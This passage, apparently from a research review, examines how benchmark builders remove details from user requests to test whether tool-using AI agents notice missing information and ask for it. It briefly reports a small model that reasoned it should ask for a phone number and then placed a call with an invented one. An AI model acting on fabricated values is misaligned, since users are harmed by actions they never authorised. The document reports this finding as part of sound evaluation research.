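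Lu and colleagues go further in the same direction. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, receives the user's last message, one parameter and the value to remove, and must delete every mention of that value. Their prompt also gives concrete rules for naturalness, whereas the prompt for GPT-4 only used the word "natural". The model must not insert a placeholder such as "[city]", ask about the missing value or remark that something is missing, and it should keep the message's tone and approximate length. Since the model rewrites only the last message, it can't remove earlier mentions of the value. Lu and colleagues therefore have the same model check each result and discard it if the value can still be inferred.

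The four prompts compare as follows:

| Prompt | Editing model | Detail to remove | Examples | Asks for reasoning | Model may decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Model chooses | 5 | Yes | No |
| Shi and colleagues | o3-mini, GPT-4o | Model chooses | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Crouse and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | Prompt specifies | 0 | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Prompt specifies | 2 | No | No |

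It makes sense for the prompts that specify the detail to omit an instruction to reason, because most of the reasoning in Yang and colleagues' prompt is about which detail to choose. A reasoning model like GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before it answers, even without being told to.

A model may not follow even a clear instruction. In another part of their system, Crouse and colleagues wanted user requests that leave out some of the steps the assistant has to take, and the prompt told the model which steps to omit. Without a filter to enforce this, the model would "quite often just ignore the instruction" and mention every step. With the filter but without the instruction, it produced tool calls that didn't match the request, so they needed both. A rule like "do not alter any other part of the dialogue" could fail in the same way, so it would be wise to check the output for compliance.

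### Tests of reasoning and examples

The closest research to a test of these components is on counterfactual edits, which are small changes to a text that alter how a model classifies it. Removing essential information from a dialogue is similar because it changes the correct label from answerable to unanswerable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had ten models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, edit texts from two datasets, one of them film reviews. It compared a plain prompt, a prompt that kept the model's original classification in the chat history, and a prompt that guided the edit with a rationale.

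The edits guided by a rationale tended to be smaller and more like the ones people make. But they weren't always the best at changing the model's own classification; the chat-history prompt did best in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. If the same holds for dialogues, written reasoning might do more to make the edits natural than to prevent still-solvable cases. That would have a drawback, because a still-solvable case is harder to notice when it reads well.

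A model may also reason correctly but not act on its reasoning. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, requests with a missing value. It identified the missing value in 95% of its responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one response it concluded that it should ask for a phone number, then made the call with an invented number. An editing model could name the right detail in its "thought" field and then leave a trace of it in the dialogue, or delete too much. Larger models may be more consistent, but a builder can't assume that correct reasoning led to a correct edit.

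What the model reasons about seems to matter too. Yang and colleagues tested this on models that had to detect missing information, which is roughly the reverse of the editing task. GPT-4o-mini judged 57.6% of source and corrupted ToolBench dialogues correctly when it answered directly, 59.0% when it first reasoned briefly in its own way, and 75.9% when it used a checklist. The checklist has the model state the user's goal, list the information needed, match it to the APIs, and check whether the user has provided it. The checklist raised the larger GPT-4o's score only from 74.5% to 77.1%, and free reasoning made that model slightly worse. An editing model that had to apply such a checklist to its own output might catch more still-solvable cases, though nobody in these studies tried that.

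The evidence on few-shot examples is even less direct. *The Brittle Compass* (2026) studied how models classify Slovak media coverage of migration. Removing the examples from its prompt lowered one Llama 4 model's score from 0.77 to 0.70 and raised another's from 0.954 to 0.959. Since two closely related models responded differently on a simple classification task, there is little reason to expect examples to affect every editing model the same way.

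Asking for a single edit may be a mistake. According to *iFlip* (2026), methods that make a counterfactual edit in one pass often fail to change the label reliably. Its method instead edits the text repeatedly, using feedback such as the classifier's confidence and the words that influenced the classifier most. It balanced changing the label with keeping the edit small better than three existing methods did. Shi and colleagues' instruction to solve the problem and edit again is a simpler version of this loop, but it relies on the editing model to detect its own mistakes.

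A direct test of a removal prompt's components could run four versions, with and without reasoning and with and without examples, on the same 100 source dialogues. This would yield 400 edits. Putri and Oh's annotators took about a minute per machine-made question, so at that pace one person could check all the edits in a working day, although tool-use dialogues would probably take longer. A sample of this size could reveal only differences of roughly ten percentage points or more, but the gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o was twice that.

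## Choosing which detail to remove and how to remove it

In the alarm dialogue, GPT-4 identified the password as essential and deleted it in the same reply, so Yang and colleagues could catch a bad choice only after the edit. Other builders first have a model list the details that could be removed, then choose from the list and ask for the edit. This lets them reject a bad choice before the edit, make several versions of one task, and decide how many details to remove and of what kind.

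Using one prompt for both decisions also has an advantage, because the model can choose a detail that can be removed without making the sentence awkward. If the detail is already chosen, the model has to remove it even when the result is awkward. None of the studies discussed here compares the two designs on the same source dialogues, so the reason to separate the steps is better control, rather than evidence of higher quality.

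### Scoring details before removing them

The pipeline behind *LHAW* separates the steps most thoroughly. Gemini 3 Flash reads a complete task and marks its segments, short pieces of text that each contain one removable fact. It classes each segment as one of the following:

- goal: what the agent should produce
- constraint: thresholds, rules or methods it should follow
- input: where the data come from
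- context: background knowledge, such as jargon or business rules

The builder can also give the model a record of a successful run and the grading checks, which show where each detail mattered.

The model then gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses a wrong value: 1 means that it fails, 0.5 that the result is worse, and 0 that the difference is cosmetic. Guessability is whether the agent could recover the right value: 1 means that it is obvious, 0.5 that the agent could discover it, and 0 that someone would have to tell it. These combine into a priority:

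priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

In one task, the agent has to calculate April's pay from an attendance file and save the result under a given name. The attendance file's name has a criticality of 1 because using the wrong file would ruin the result. Its guessability is 0.5 because the agent could find the file by listing the folder, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The output file's name also has a criticality of 1, but its guessability is 0 because nothing in the folder reveals it. Its priority is therefore 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, which makes it the better detail to remove.

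Multiplying the scores gives a detail a priority of 0 if it is either harmless to remove or obvious. The email address in the alarm dialogue, for example, would have a criticality of 0. But the scale is coarse, since the only possible priorities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A vital detail that the agent could look up and a minor one that it could not can both have a priority of 0.5, though they would make very different test items.

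A more serious weakness is that both scores are based on the original task, not the edited request. In the request for users aged 18 to 34, the age range would presumably get the highest priority, even though the request is still complete without it. Removing the output file name is also questionable, because the grading program accepts only one name, while a real user might be happy with any sensible name if the agent said where it had saved the file. A builder could fix this weakness by adding a third score for how complete the request would look without the detail. Pu and colleagues instead use later trials with agents to filter out edits that create a new task.

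### Deleting a detail or blurring it

In Pu and colleagues' method, the model can remove the chosen segment by deleting it or by replacing it with either vague language, such as "the file", or a generic phrase, such as "appropriate format". In all three cases, the prompt requires the model to remove every occurrence of the detail and keep the text natural.

One task asks an agent to format a spreadsheet, with header cells in sky blue (#87CEEB) and all values horizontally centred. The three operations change these two requirements as follows:

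| Operation | Header colour | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | No colour given | "in their cells" |
| Make vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Make generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

Deleting the colour works well, because the agent still has to change it but doesn't know what to change it to. Deleting the alignment produces "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which no user would write. Making the alignment vague removes almost no information, since most people would take "centered" to mean horizontally centred. The vague colour is a better test item, because the agent can tell from "a specific shade" that the user has one in mind.

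Replacing the detail with a generic phrase is the most doubtful method. A user who asks for "an appropriate color" seems to be leaving the choice to the agent. An agent that picks a pleasant grey has done what the user asked, but it fails the check for #87CEEB. The edit may therefore lower the success rate without making the request unanswerable.

Pu and colleagues compared the operations on 233 candidate edits of 13 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts after deletion, 27.5% after generic replacement and 19.2% after vague replacement. It had solved 69.2% of the complete tasks. They suggest that a vague reference leads an agent to make a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may help it notice the gap and ask. This is plausible, but the comparison covers one model and a few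 tasks, and they report only whether the agent succeeded, not whether it asked. The released version of *LHAW* uses only deletion.

Deleting the detail seems the best default for a benchmark of unanswerable requests. It doesn't suggest that the agent may choose for itself, and a reviewer can easily see what was removed. Vague wording is still worth testing because people talk that way, but it is better scored separately.

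### Removing one detail or two

A builder can also make a task harder by removing more details. Pu and colleagues tested this on 100 edited tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents choose among tools from many different services. Judging by their counts, 38 of the tasks lack one segment and 62 lack two. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts, first without and then with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. All the models are from late 2025.

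| Model | Complete task | One removed | Two removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 38.7 | 73.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 43.5 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 68.4 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 35.5 | 76.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 38.7 | 63.2 | 66.1 |

On average, success fell from 96% on the complete tasks to about 50% with one segment removed and 39% with two. The first removal caused most of the drop, which is consistent with a single missing detail often being enough to block a task. When the models could ask questions, they did about as well with two details missing as with one. This suggests that a second removal mainly makes guessing harder.

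These figures don't show how much harm removing a detail does in general. Each edited task comes from a different original, so the tasks with one removal and those with two are not versions of the same tasks. Pu and colleagues also kept only tasks that three of the models could solve when complete, then chose edits so that agents had failed every trial on half of them. This selection partly ensured a large drop.

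The kind of detail removed also affects how often models succeed, but the effect differs between benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, the five models solved an average of 83% of the tasks with missing context and about a third of those with a missing constraint, although only about a dozen tasks lacked context. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair code, success averaged 61% when part of the goal was missing and 75% or more for every other kind of detail. A builder who wants hard items therefore can't assume that removing the same kind of detail will work on every benchmark.

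### Missing and ambiguous information

Vague wording was the hardest for Gemini 3 Flash, but *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did worse when information was missing than when it was ambiguous. The study adapted 48 tasks from two existing agent benchmarks and made six variants of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the variants from written instructions, and the authors reviewed them. Each of five models attempted every original task and variant three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that manage a model's tools and memory), for a total of 20,160 runs.

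In the complete version of one example task, the user asks for the number of lines in a file, as a single integer. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the user asks the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal includes the file's name and some things the agent must not do, but leaves out what the user wants.

A run succeeds if the agent completes the original task and obeys all its original restrictions. Agents that asked a question got no reply, so Huang and colleagues also estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run with a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. The success rates, in percent, were:

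| Information affected | Ambiguous, observed | Missing, observed | Ambiguous, if answered | Missing, if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 | 31.6 | 36.6 |
| Context | 27.8 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint | 33.7 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 3.2 |

Success on the complete tasks was 76.5%.

The zero for missing constraints is weak evidence about unanswerable requests. "Constraint" here means a rule about what the agent may access or do, whereas in *LHAW* it also covers details such as a colour code or an age range. In one task, the agent must find meeting times without opening certain protected files. The variant drops this rule and encourages the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". An agent that does so fails for breaking a rule it was never given. Agents completed 77.5% of the tasks with missing constraints, slightly more than with full information, so the requests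 were answerable.

The results for goals are more informative. The observed score counts it as a failure when an agent finds no goal and stops to ask, even though this is good behavior. Under the estimate with answers, the order reverses, and agents do better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one, presumably because they asked much more often when the request had no goal. This fits the suggestion by Pu and colleagues that a missing detail is easier to notice than a vague one. However, the estimate is generous because it assumes that any question, however poor, gets the agent all the missing information.

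The two studies also use their terms differently. In *LHAW*, all three operations are supposed to remove the exact value, and only the wording left behind differs. In *AM-Bench*, the ambiguous variants usually keep some of the information, such as a weaker version of a rule, while the missing ones remove more. Huang and colleagues also edited the descriptions of the agent's tools, so the two forms can differ in more than the request. Agents unsurprisingly succeed more often when they have more information. The results don't conflict, because *LHAW* mainly varies how a gap is worded, while *AM-Bench* also varies how large it is.

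### Removing categories, context or attributes

Some builders remove whole categories of information. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) edited 500 software problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. GPT-5 first identified which of six categories each report contained, such as error messages, steps to reproduce the problem or expected behaviour, and quoted the relevant passages. It then rewrote the report without a random selection of those categories. Doing this three times per report produced 1,500 versions, of which the researchers checked 50. On a sample of 700, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

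Choosing categories at random helps to show which omissions matter. Error information had the strongest association with success, though the uncertainty is too large to rank the categories firmly. But the categories overlap, so removing one can damage another. For example, one report includes a proposal to warn users before a change in how a program stores data. GPT-5 had listed this warning under both implementation details and expected behaviour. Only expected behaviour was supposed to be removed, but the rewritten report omits the warning entirely and ends with a question about what notice users should get, which the original had already answered. Some of the fall in success may therefore come from unintended losses.

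Kirichenko and colleagues used a much simpler method for the mathematics and science questions in *AbstentionBench*. A program searched three existing datasets for problems with some text before the final question, then kept each original and made a copy with only the final question. No language model rewrote anything, so the procedure takes little compute and is easy to repeat. For the medical dataset MediQ, they similarly removed everything about the patient.

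Copies with all the context removed test whether a model notices a glaring gap, rather than a single missing detail. Even so, the models hardly ever declined to answer MediQ questions that had no patient information. Removing all the context also doesn't guarantee that a question becomes unanswerable. Kirichenko and colleagues left out a version of Natural Questions, a dataset of web searches, because many of its supposedly unanswerable queries could be answered without the accompanying text.

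*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) removes details more selectively. In half of a set of shopping tasks, it removes attributes such as "black" or "leather" but keeps the product type and price limit. In half of a set of household tasks, it removes either the object or its destination, which gives instructions like "put a mug somewhere". These edits are easy to automate, but many only broaden the request. An agent can put a mug somewhere without asking. A shopper who asks for a shirt probably has a colour in mind, so a question makes more sense there, but the shop still sells shirts that match the request as worded.

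### Recording what was removed

Matsnev's two benchmarks label each task as underspecified or not. An agent that asks for clarification on an underspecified task receives the complete original goal, even if its question is vague or irrelevant. The labels are enough to test whether an agent asks at the right time, but not whether it asks for the missing detail, such as a colour.

AskBench, a benchmark from *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026), keeps a more detailed record. A single prompt has a language model rewrite a question, summarize what it removed, and list every missing point. In one example, the original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The edited version says only that a patient has chest pain and asks for the diagnosis from an ECG. The list contains the patient's age, the medical history, the sudden onset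 and the ECG findings. A builder can therefore get a usable record without a separate step for choosing the details.

A simulated user consults the list and reveals only what the assistant asks for. A judging model uses it to check which points the assistant obtained before answering. If the answer is wrong, Zhao and colleagues can see whether the assistant lacked a particular fact or had them all and reasoned badly. They can also count the questions the assistant asks after it has all the information it needs.

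This only works if the list is right. A check of 50 items found an average of 3.7 missing points per item. The lists were complete or nearly complete for 45 of the items, but some included points that were not decisive. The test results suggest that such points may be common. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of the edited questions correctly, but it had obtained every listed point in only 12.4% of the cases where it gave an answer. It therefore got roughly 44% of the questions right without all the supposedly missing information. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since many questions are multiple-choice, but others must have been answerable from what remained. A score that requires every point also penalizes an assistant for not asking unnecessary questions.

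*LHAW* stores the exact words it removed, their class and scores, questions a good agent might ask, and the mistake a wrong guess would cause. A program can use the exact words to search the edited text for leftovers, and a reviewer doesn't have to work out what the editing model removed. The simulated user answers only questions about the removed segments. For anything else, it tells the agent to use its own judgement, so an agent can't get the answer by asking about everything.

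The reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for Yang and colleagues may name the removed detail, but a program can't easily use free text for scoring. Comparing a corrupted dialogue with its source recovers the deleted words, but not why they mattered. This comparison is useful even when a record exists, because the record shows what the model meant to remove, which may differ from what it actually removed. In the report about data storage, the comparison would have revealed that the warning was deleted too. The record also has to be kept where the tested agent can't read it, especially if the agent can browse files. Huang and colleagues keep their notes on each edit outside the agent's workspace for this reason.

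## What makes an edited dialogue natural and realistic

A record of the removed words helps a reviewer check whether a request is still answerable, but not whether the edited dialogue is realistic. "Realistic" can mean four different things:

- grammatical: the sentences are well formed
- coherent: each turn fits the one before it
- plausible: a person in the user's situation might say this
- representative: the whole set of dialogues omits the same things that real users omit, about as often

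A dialogue counts as natural if it is grammatical, coherent and plausible. Representativeness is a property of the whole set of dialogues, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time can't judge it. The missing password in the alarm dialogue looks like an ordinary slip. If two thirds of a benchmark's dialogues lacked a password, each could still look ordinary, and a reviewer might approve them all. Someone would have to count how often each kind of detail was removed and compare that with how often it is missing from real requests.

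The mix of missing details can change a model's score a great deal. Suppose a model overlooks 10% of missing passwords and 60% of missing dates. On a benchmark with four missing passwords for every missing date, it overlooks 20% of the omissions. If real users leave out four dates for every password, it will overlook 50% of theirs. Benchmark builders who know the real proportions can correct for this by weighting the results, but few know them.

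Discarding unnatural edits may make a set of dialogues less representative of real ones. A topic that the assistant keeps mentioning is harder to remove cleanly than a password at the end of a list, so reviewers will probably reject more of the edits that remove topics, even if real users are often vague about topics.

### Announced and silent omissions

Yang and colleagues rejected a dialogue about sustainable development goals in which the assistant asks for a keyword and the user replies, "Can you help me find information?" The sentence is grammatical, and people often open a chat with something like it, but it is incoherent as a reply to that question. The problem comes partly from the source dialogue, where the assistant asks for a keyword that the user's first message has already given, and the user simply repeats it. This gave GPT-4 little chance of producing a natural gap in the information.

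The dialogue about an unnamed symptom, which seems to have passed review, is harder to judge. When the assistant asks for the symptom, the user replies, "I prefer not to specify right now." The reply is grammatical and responds to the question. People do withhold health details from machines, but the reply is less plausible here because the user came to look up a symptom and can't get help without naming it.

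In the reply, the user also mentions the omission, whereas people who forget a detail usually just leave it out. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes 599 queries that people edited by hand to leave out details without saying so. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" To find that gap, a model has to identify that the weather tool needs a place and that the user gave none. In the symptom dialogue, it only has to detect the user's refusal.

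ChatGPT's explanations in two dialogues suggest that the test is easier when the user announces the gap, though these are only two examples. Its explanation of the gap in the symptom dialogue was correct. In the dialogue about a bank balance, the user leaves out a password without saying so. ChatGPT again concluded that it couldn't make the call, but its explanation cited a missing token and didn't account for the API that issues one.

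An assistant should usually ask for a missing detail. But when a user says they are leaving one out, such as a symptom, a good assistant would explain why it needs the detail instead of asking for it again. Builders who want to test whether models ask at the right time should therefore score these dialogues separately.

Sometimes it is natural for a user to say outright that they are not providing a detail. Earlier in the bank dialogue, the assistant asks for the user's token and the user replies, "No, I don't have it," which is plausible because few people would know such a code. But the user with the symptom knows the detail and gives no reason for withholding it. A good way to judge plausibility is to ask why the user in a given dialogue would leave out the detail.

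### What real users leave out

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that omissions made by a model may differ from those of real people. One difference is the length of the messages. In *HammerBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed anonymized logs from users of mobile assistants and found that 76% of the queries had fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The corrupted ToolBench messages average 51 words. Removing a detail from such a message leaves a long, carefully worded request with one gap, unlike most requests people make to their phones.

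HammerBench's incomplete queries are closer to real ones in length, which the logs informed, but a model wrote them and chose what to leave out. For each of the benchmark's APIs, it predicted which parameters people would most commonly mention, then wrote queries containing only those. Automatic checks and manual inspection left 3,240 incomplete queries. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also deliberately added situations that are rare in the logs, which makes the benchmark more thorough but less representative.

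Matching the average length isn't enough either. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compares 1,000 real queries to a question-answering system with synthetic sets of the same size. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote two of those sets, one in keywords and one in conversational questions:

| | Real queries | Synthetic keywords | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 7.0 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| One word | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
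| Two or three words | 18.5% | 10.9% | 0.6% |
| Four to seven words | 42.2% | 57.9% | 8.5% |

The synthetic keywords have nearly the right average length but include almost no one-word queries. Only 21% of the real queries were well-formed sentences, so a reviewer who insisted on good grammar would reject much of what people type. People may write to an assistant in fuller sentences, but a builder should still be careful about treating bad grammar as a sign of a bad edit.

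*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* has the most direct comparison of omissions made by a model with those made by people. Three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks and often rephrased a question after seeing the answer. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these first questions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as what to compare. GPT-5.4 mini then removed the same kinds of information from the final questions, so that each edited question could be paired with the researcher's own first question. When asked which question in a pair was machine-written, GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

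This is encouraging, although GPT-4o is an old model and a stronger one might do better. The test also compares one pair at a time, so it measures plausibility, not whether the overall mix of omissions is realistic. The benchmark produced by the same procedure has a different mix from the researchers' own omissions. Of its 1,036 questions with one kind of information removed, only 150 (14%) lack a preference, while preferences made up about 29% of the researchers' omissions in these three categories. This is probably because the original benchmark questions seldom stated a preference, and an edit can only remove what its source contains. Similarly, API-Bank has many logins, so missing passwords are easy to produce regardless of how often real users forget them.

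Deleting details from a complete message also can't reproduce some of the reasons real users leave things out. A researcher may omit a technical term because they don't know it yet, or discover what they want only after reading a first answer. When the assistant asks for the missing detail, a real user sometimes can't supply it, but the user in an edited dialogue can because their original message included it.

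People also reveal information more gradually than language models do when playing users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 language models acting as customers. Short messages made up 29% of the human turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. A simulated customer might open with a name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person might just ask for help with "a return under Sarah". The agent serving the customers completed 63.6% of the tasks with humans and more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

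Edited dialogues can have the same flaw, because the source user has said everything, and removing one detail leaves a user who is unusually forthcoming about the rest. A real customer may leave out several details at the start. More human-like instructions don't easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues tried them with GPT-5-mini, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

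Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, developed a way to measure representativeness. For coding and for writing, they took 5,000 real conversations and had 24 simulated users pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. They then compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each group, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

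JS = ½ Σ P(c) log(P(c) / M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log(Q(c) / M(c))

Here P(c) is the share of real conversations in group c, Q(c) is the share of simulated ones, and M(c) is the average of the two. The divergence is zero when the shares match in every group, and it grows as they differ. On coding tasks, the divergence was 0.028 between two sets of real users and 0.246 between real users and the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini produced too few terse messages and too many greetings and thanks. A builder could use the same formula for corrupted dialogues, with one group for each kind of missing detail.

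These results apply only partly to edited dialogues, because an editing model changes only a few of the user's words, whereas a simulator writes all of them. The corrupted API-Bank dialogues therefore keep most of the human annotators' wording, but ChatGPT wrote the original ToolBench messages. Mehri and colleagues also found that simulators were fairly close to real users in the requests they made and the context they gave, but less close in how they expressed themselves.

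Having people write the requests doesn't guarantee a representative set either. For *MultiVerse* (2026), annotators wrote requests that lack details such as the time of a family dinner. The 199 multi-turn tasks in its validation set have 268 hidden details, typically one per task. People can probably make these omissions sound natural more reliably than a model can. But the annotators left details out because their job required it, so their choices don't show what people forget.

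### Wording that gives away the label

A natural dialogue can still contain a clue to its label that is unrelated to the missing information. Such a clue, called an annotation artifact, is a pattern in wording or length that comes from how people or models made the data. For example, if many corrupted dialogues ended with a vague plea for help, a model could learn to answer "no" whenever a dialogue ended that way, without checking what information the tools require.

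Artifacts became widely known in 2018 through research on natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. separately showed that a classifier could often guess the answer without seeing the first sentence. Crowdworkers had written each second sentence to fit a requested label, often making a contradiction by using the word "nobody" or saying that someone was asleep. According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), in some crowdsourced datasets the question alone can also reveal whether it is answerable.

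Language models can make the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4 and two other models the crowdworkers' instructions, then trained classifiers on the second sentences alone. The best classifier for each dataset was right 72% of the time on the crowdworkers' data and 86–96% of the time on the models' data. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's data, and GPT-4 used "swimming" almost only in contradictions. Two of the words that marked Llama 2's sentences as neutral came from an example in the prompt, so the five examples that Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 could have left similar traces.

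Reading items one by one would not have revealed that GPT-4's labels were much easier to guess than the crowdworkers', because a sentence in which two women go swimming does not look odd on its own. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 items from each dataset, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the crowdworkers', so GPT-4's data looked slightly better.

To test corrupted dialogues for artifacts, a builder can train a classifier on the user's words without showing it the tool list. Both dialogues in a matched pair should go into the training data or both into the test data, so that the classifier isn't tested on a dialogue after training on its near-copy. Since half the dialogues are corrupted, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A much higher score suggests artifacts but doesn't prove them, because the classifier may be using legitimate clues, such as the missing place in "What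 is the weather?" The builder therefore also has to check which words the classifier relies on. A phrase like "prefer not to specify" is an artifact if it appears mainly in corrupted dialogues. A second classifier that sees only the length of each message can show whether length also predicts the label.

Yang and colleagues don't report such a test, but their figures suggest that utterance length is a weak clue to whether a dialogue was corrupted. Utterances average 18.9 words in the corrupted API-Bank dialogues and 17.7 in the dialogues with a swapped tool, whose wording is unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two sets don't contain exactly the same dialogues. Without examples, GPT-4 classified only 57% of the source and corrupted ToolBench dialogues correctly, so the wording can't have made the label obvious to it. It scored 89% on API-Bank, which could reflect real skill, artifacts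 or both. A trained classifier might find subtler clues than GPT-4 did, and these would matter most if someone used the dialogues to train a model.

To prevent artifacts, a builder could also edit some dialogues in ways that leave them answerable, such as deleting the email address in the alarm dialogue, which is inessential, and keep the label "answerable". A model that only recognized signs of editing would then get these dialogues wrong. Yang and colleagues could have used some of the edits they discarded as still solvable, such as the GUID request, for this purpose.

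Stricter rules for the editing model can also help. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a model changes the gender markers in texts. It must keep each result between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original word count and leave everything else unchanged, even awkward phrasing. The rule about awkward phrasing would also be useful for dialogues. If the model tidied up each message as it removed a detail, the corrupted dialogues would read more smoothly than their sources, which would show that they had been edited.

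### Failures on untypical requests

A benchmark builder can reasonably object that a test doesn't have to be typical to reveal a failure. If a model invents a password in one natural dialogue, that is a real fault, even if users rarely forget their passwords. An edited request can also be compared with its complete version, which a real incomplete request usually lacks.

This is why *Ambig-SWE* (2025) uses edited requests. GPT-4o rewrote detailed software problem reports with less information, and the researchers compared the rewrites with reports that were vague to begin with. Some of the real reports were similarly vague, but the researchers didn't test agents on them because, without a complete version, they couldn't measure how much the missing information mattered. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) applies the same idea to linguistic puzzles by deleting one example from each, so the solvable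 and unsolvable versions differ only in that example.

*Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) combines realism with control by starting from what real users wanted to find, then removing details such as the time or region. Its 518 queries aren't a typical sample, because they deliberately include only cases where a clarifying question should help a lot.

If an edited dialogue is incoherent, a model may fail because of the incoherence rather than the missing detail. A failure on an unusual but natural request shows that the model can make that mistake, but not how often it will do so with real users. Success on an unusual request can mean even less, since a model that handles a missing detail when the dialogue points it out may still overlook one that isn't mentioned.

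Builders who can't measure how often an omission occurs can still check whether it occurs at all. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) does this for messages that contain pasted text. Its 300 test examples are not a random sample, so the researchers searched two large collections of real chats just to confirm that people write messages of this general form. A similar check on corrupted dialogues would need to find only a few real examples of each kind of omission. It would probably find many people who forget to give a date, but few who ask about a symptom and then refuse to name it.

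## Human review: who checks, what they ask and how far they agree

Yang and colleagues kept none of GPT-4's edits without reading them. Two of them, both with at least a bachelor's degree in computer science, read every item independently, discussed the ones they disagreed about, and refined their rules as they went along. They discarded a removal on any of five grounds:

- GPT-4 removed only inessential information, so the APIs could still fulfil the request
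- GPT-4 removed one of several requests, and the APIs could still handle the rest
- the conversation became unnatural or ungrammatical
- the edited dialogue was identical to the original
- the last turn no longer belonged to the user

A reviewer can quickly see that a dialogue is unchanged or that it ends with the assistant speaking. Checking whether the assistant can still fulfil the request takes much longer, because the reviewer has to trace the APIs back from the alarm to the token and from the token to the password. Naturalness is partly a matter of taste, and the two reviewers seem to have been fairly tolerant. For example, they apparently kept the dialogue about the unnamed symptom.

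The prompt required GPT-4 to leave the rest of the dialogue unchanged, but none of the five grounds for discarding a removal covers extra edits. If GPT-4 deleted a password and also reworded another turn, the result could pass as long as it read well, and the matched pair would then differ in more than the password. Yang and colleagues don't report how many removals they discarded on each ground. Anyone trying to improve the prompt would need those counts to know whether GPT-4 mostly left requests solvable or mostly wrote awkward dialogues.

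The table shows how many items survived, again assuming one attempt per instance.

| Source | Instances | Removals kept | Tool swaps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank | 450 | 304 (68%) | 423 (94%) |
| ToolBench | 764 | 406 (53%) | 477 (62%) |

On ToolBench, the reviewers also discarded 38% of the tool swaps, which a program made without GPT-4. Poor editing by GPT-4 is therefore not the only reason so few items survived there. After a swap, another API in a ToolBench item can often still do what the user asks. In one discarded item, a user wants unique identifiers for a database, and the program replaced the API that generates them with another that also does so. On API-Bank, swaps rarely failed but the reviewers still rejected about a third of the removals, so GPT-4's editing is more likely to have caused those failures.

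### Measuring agreement

Having two reviewers helps mainly because their disagreements show which items are doubtful. Yang and colleagues write that they refined their rules until they reached "a high level of agreement", but they give no figure. A figure from the end of that process would be hard to interpret, because the reviewers had already discussed the same items. A better measure of agreement would come from having both reviewers apply the finished rules, without discussion, to items neither has seen.

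Vijayvargiya and colleagues did something similar for their six categories of information in software problem reports. Two of them coded 30 reports separately, settled their differences and worked through the rest of a set of 112. They then tried the categories on 50 new reports and needed no additional categories. This tested whether the categories were complete, but did not test whether two people would apply them the same way.

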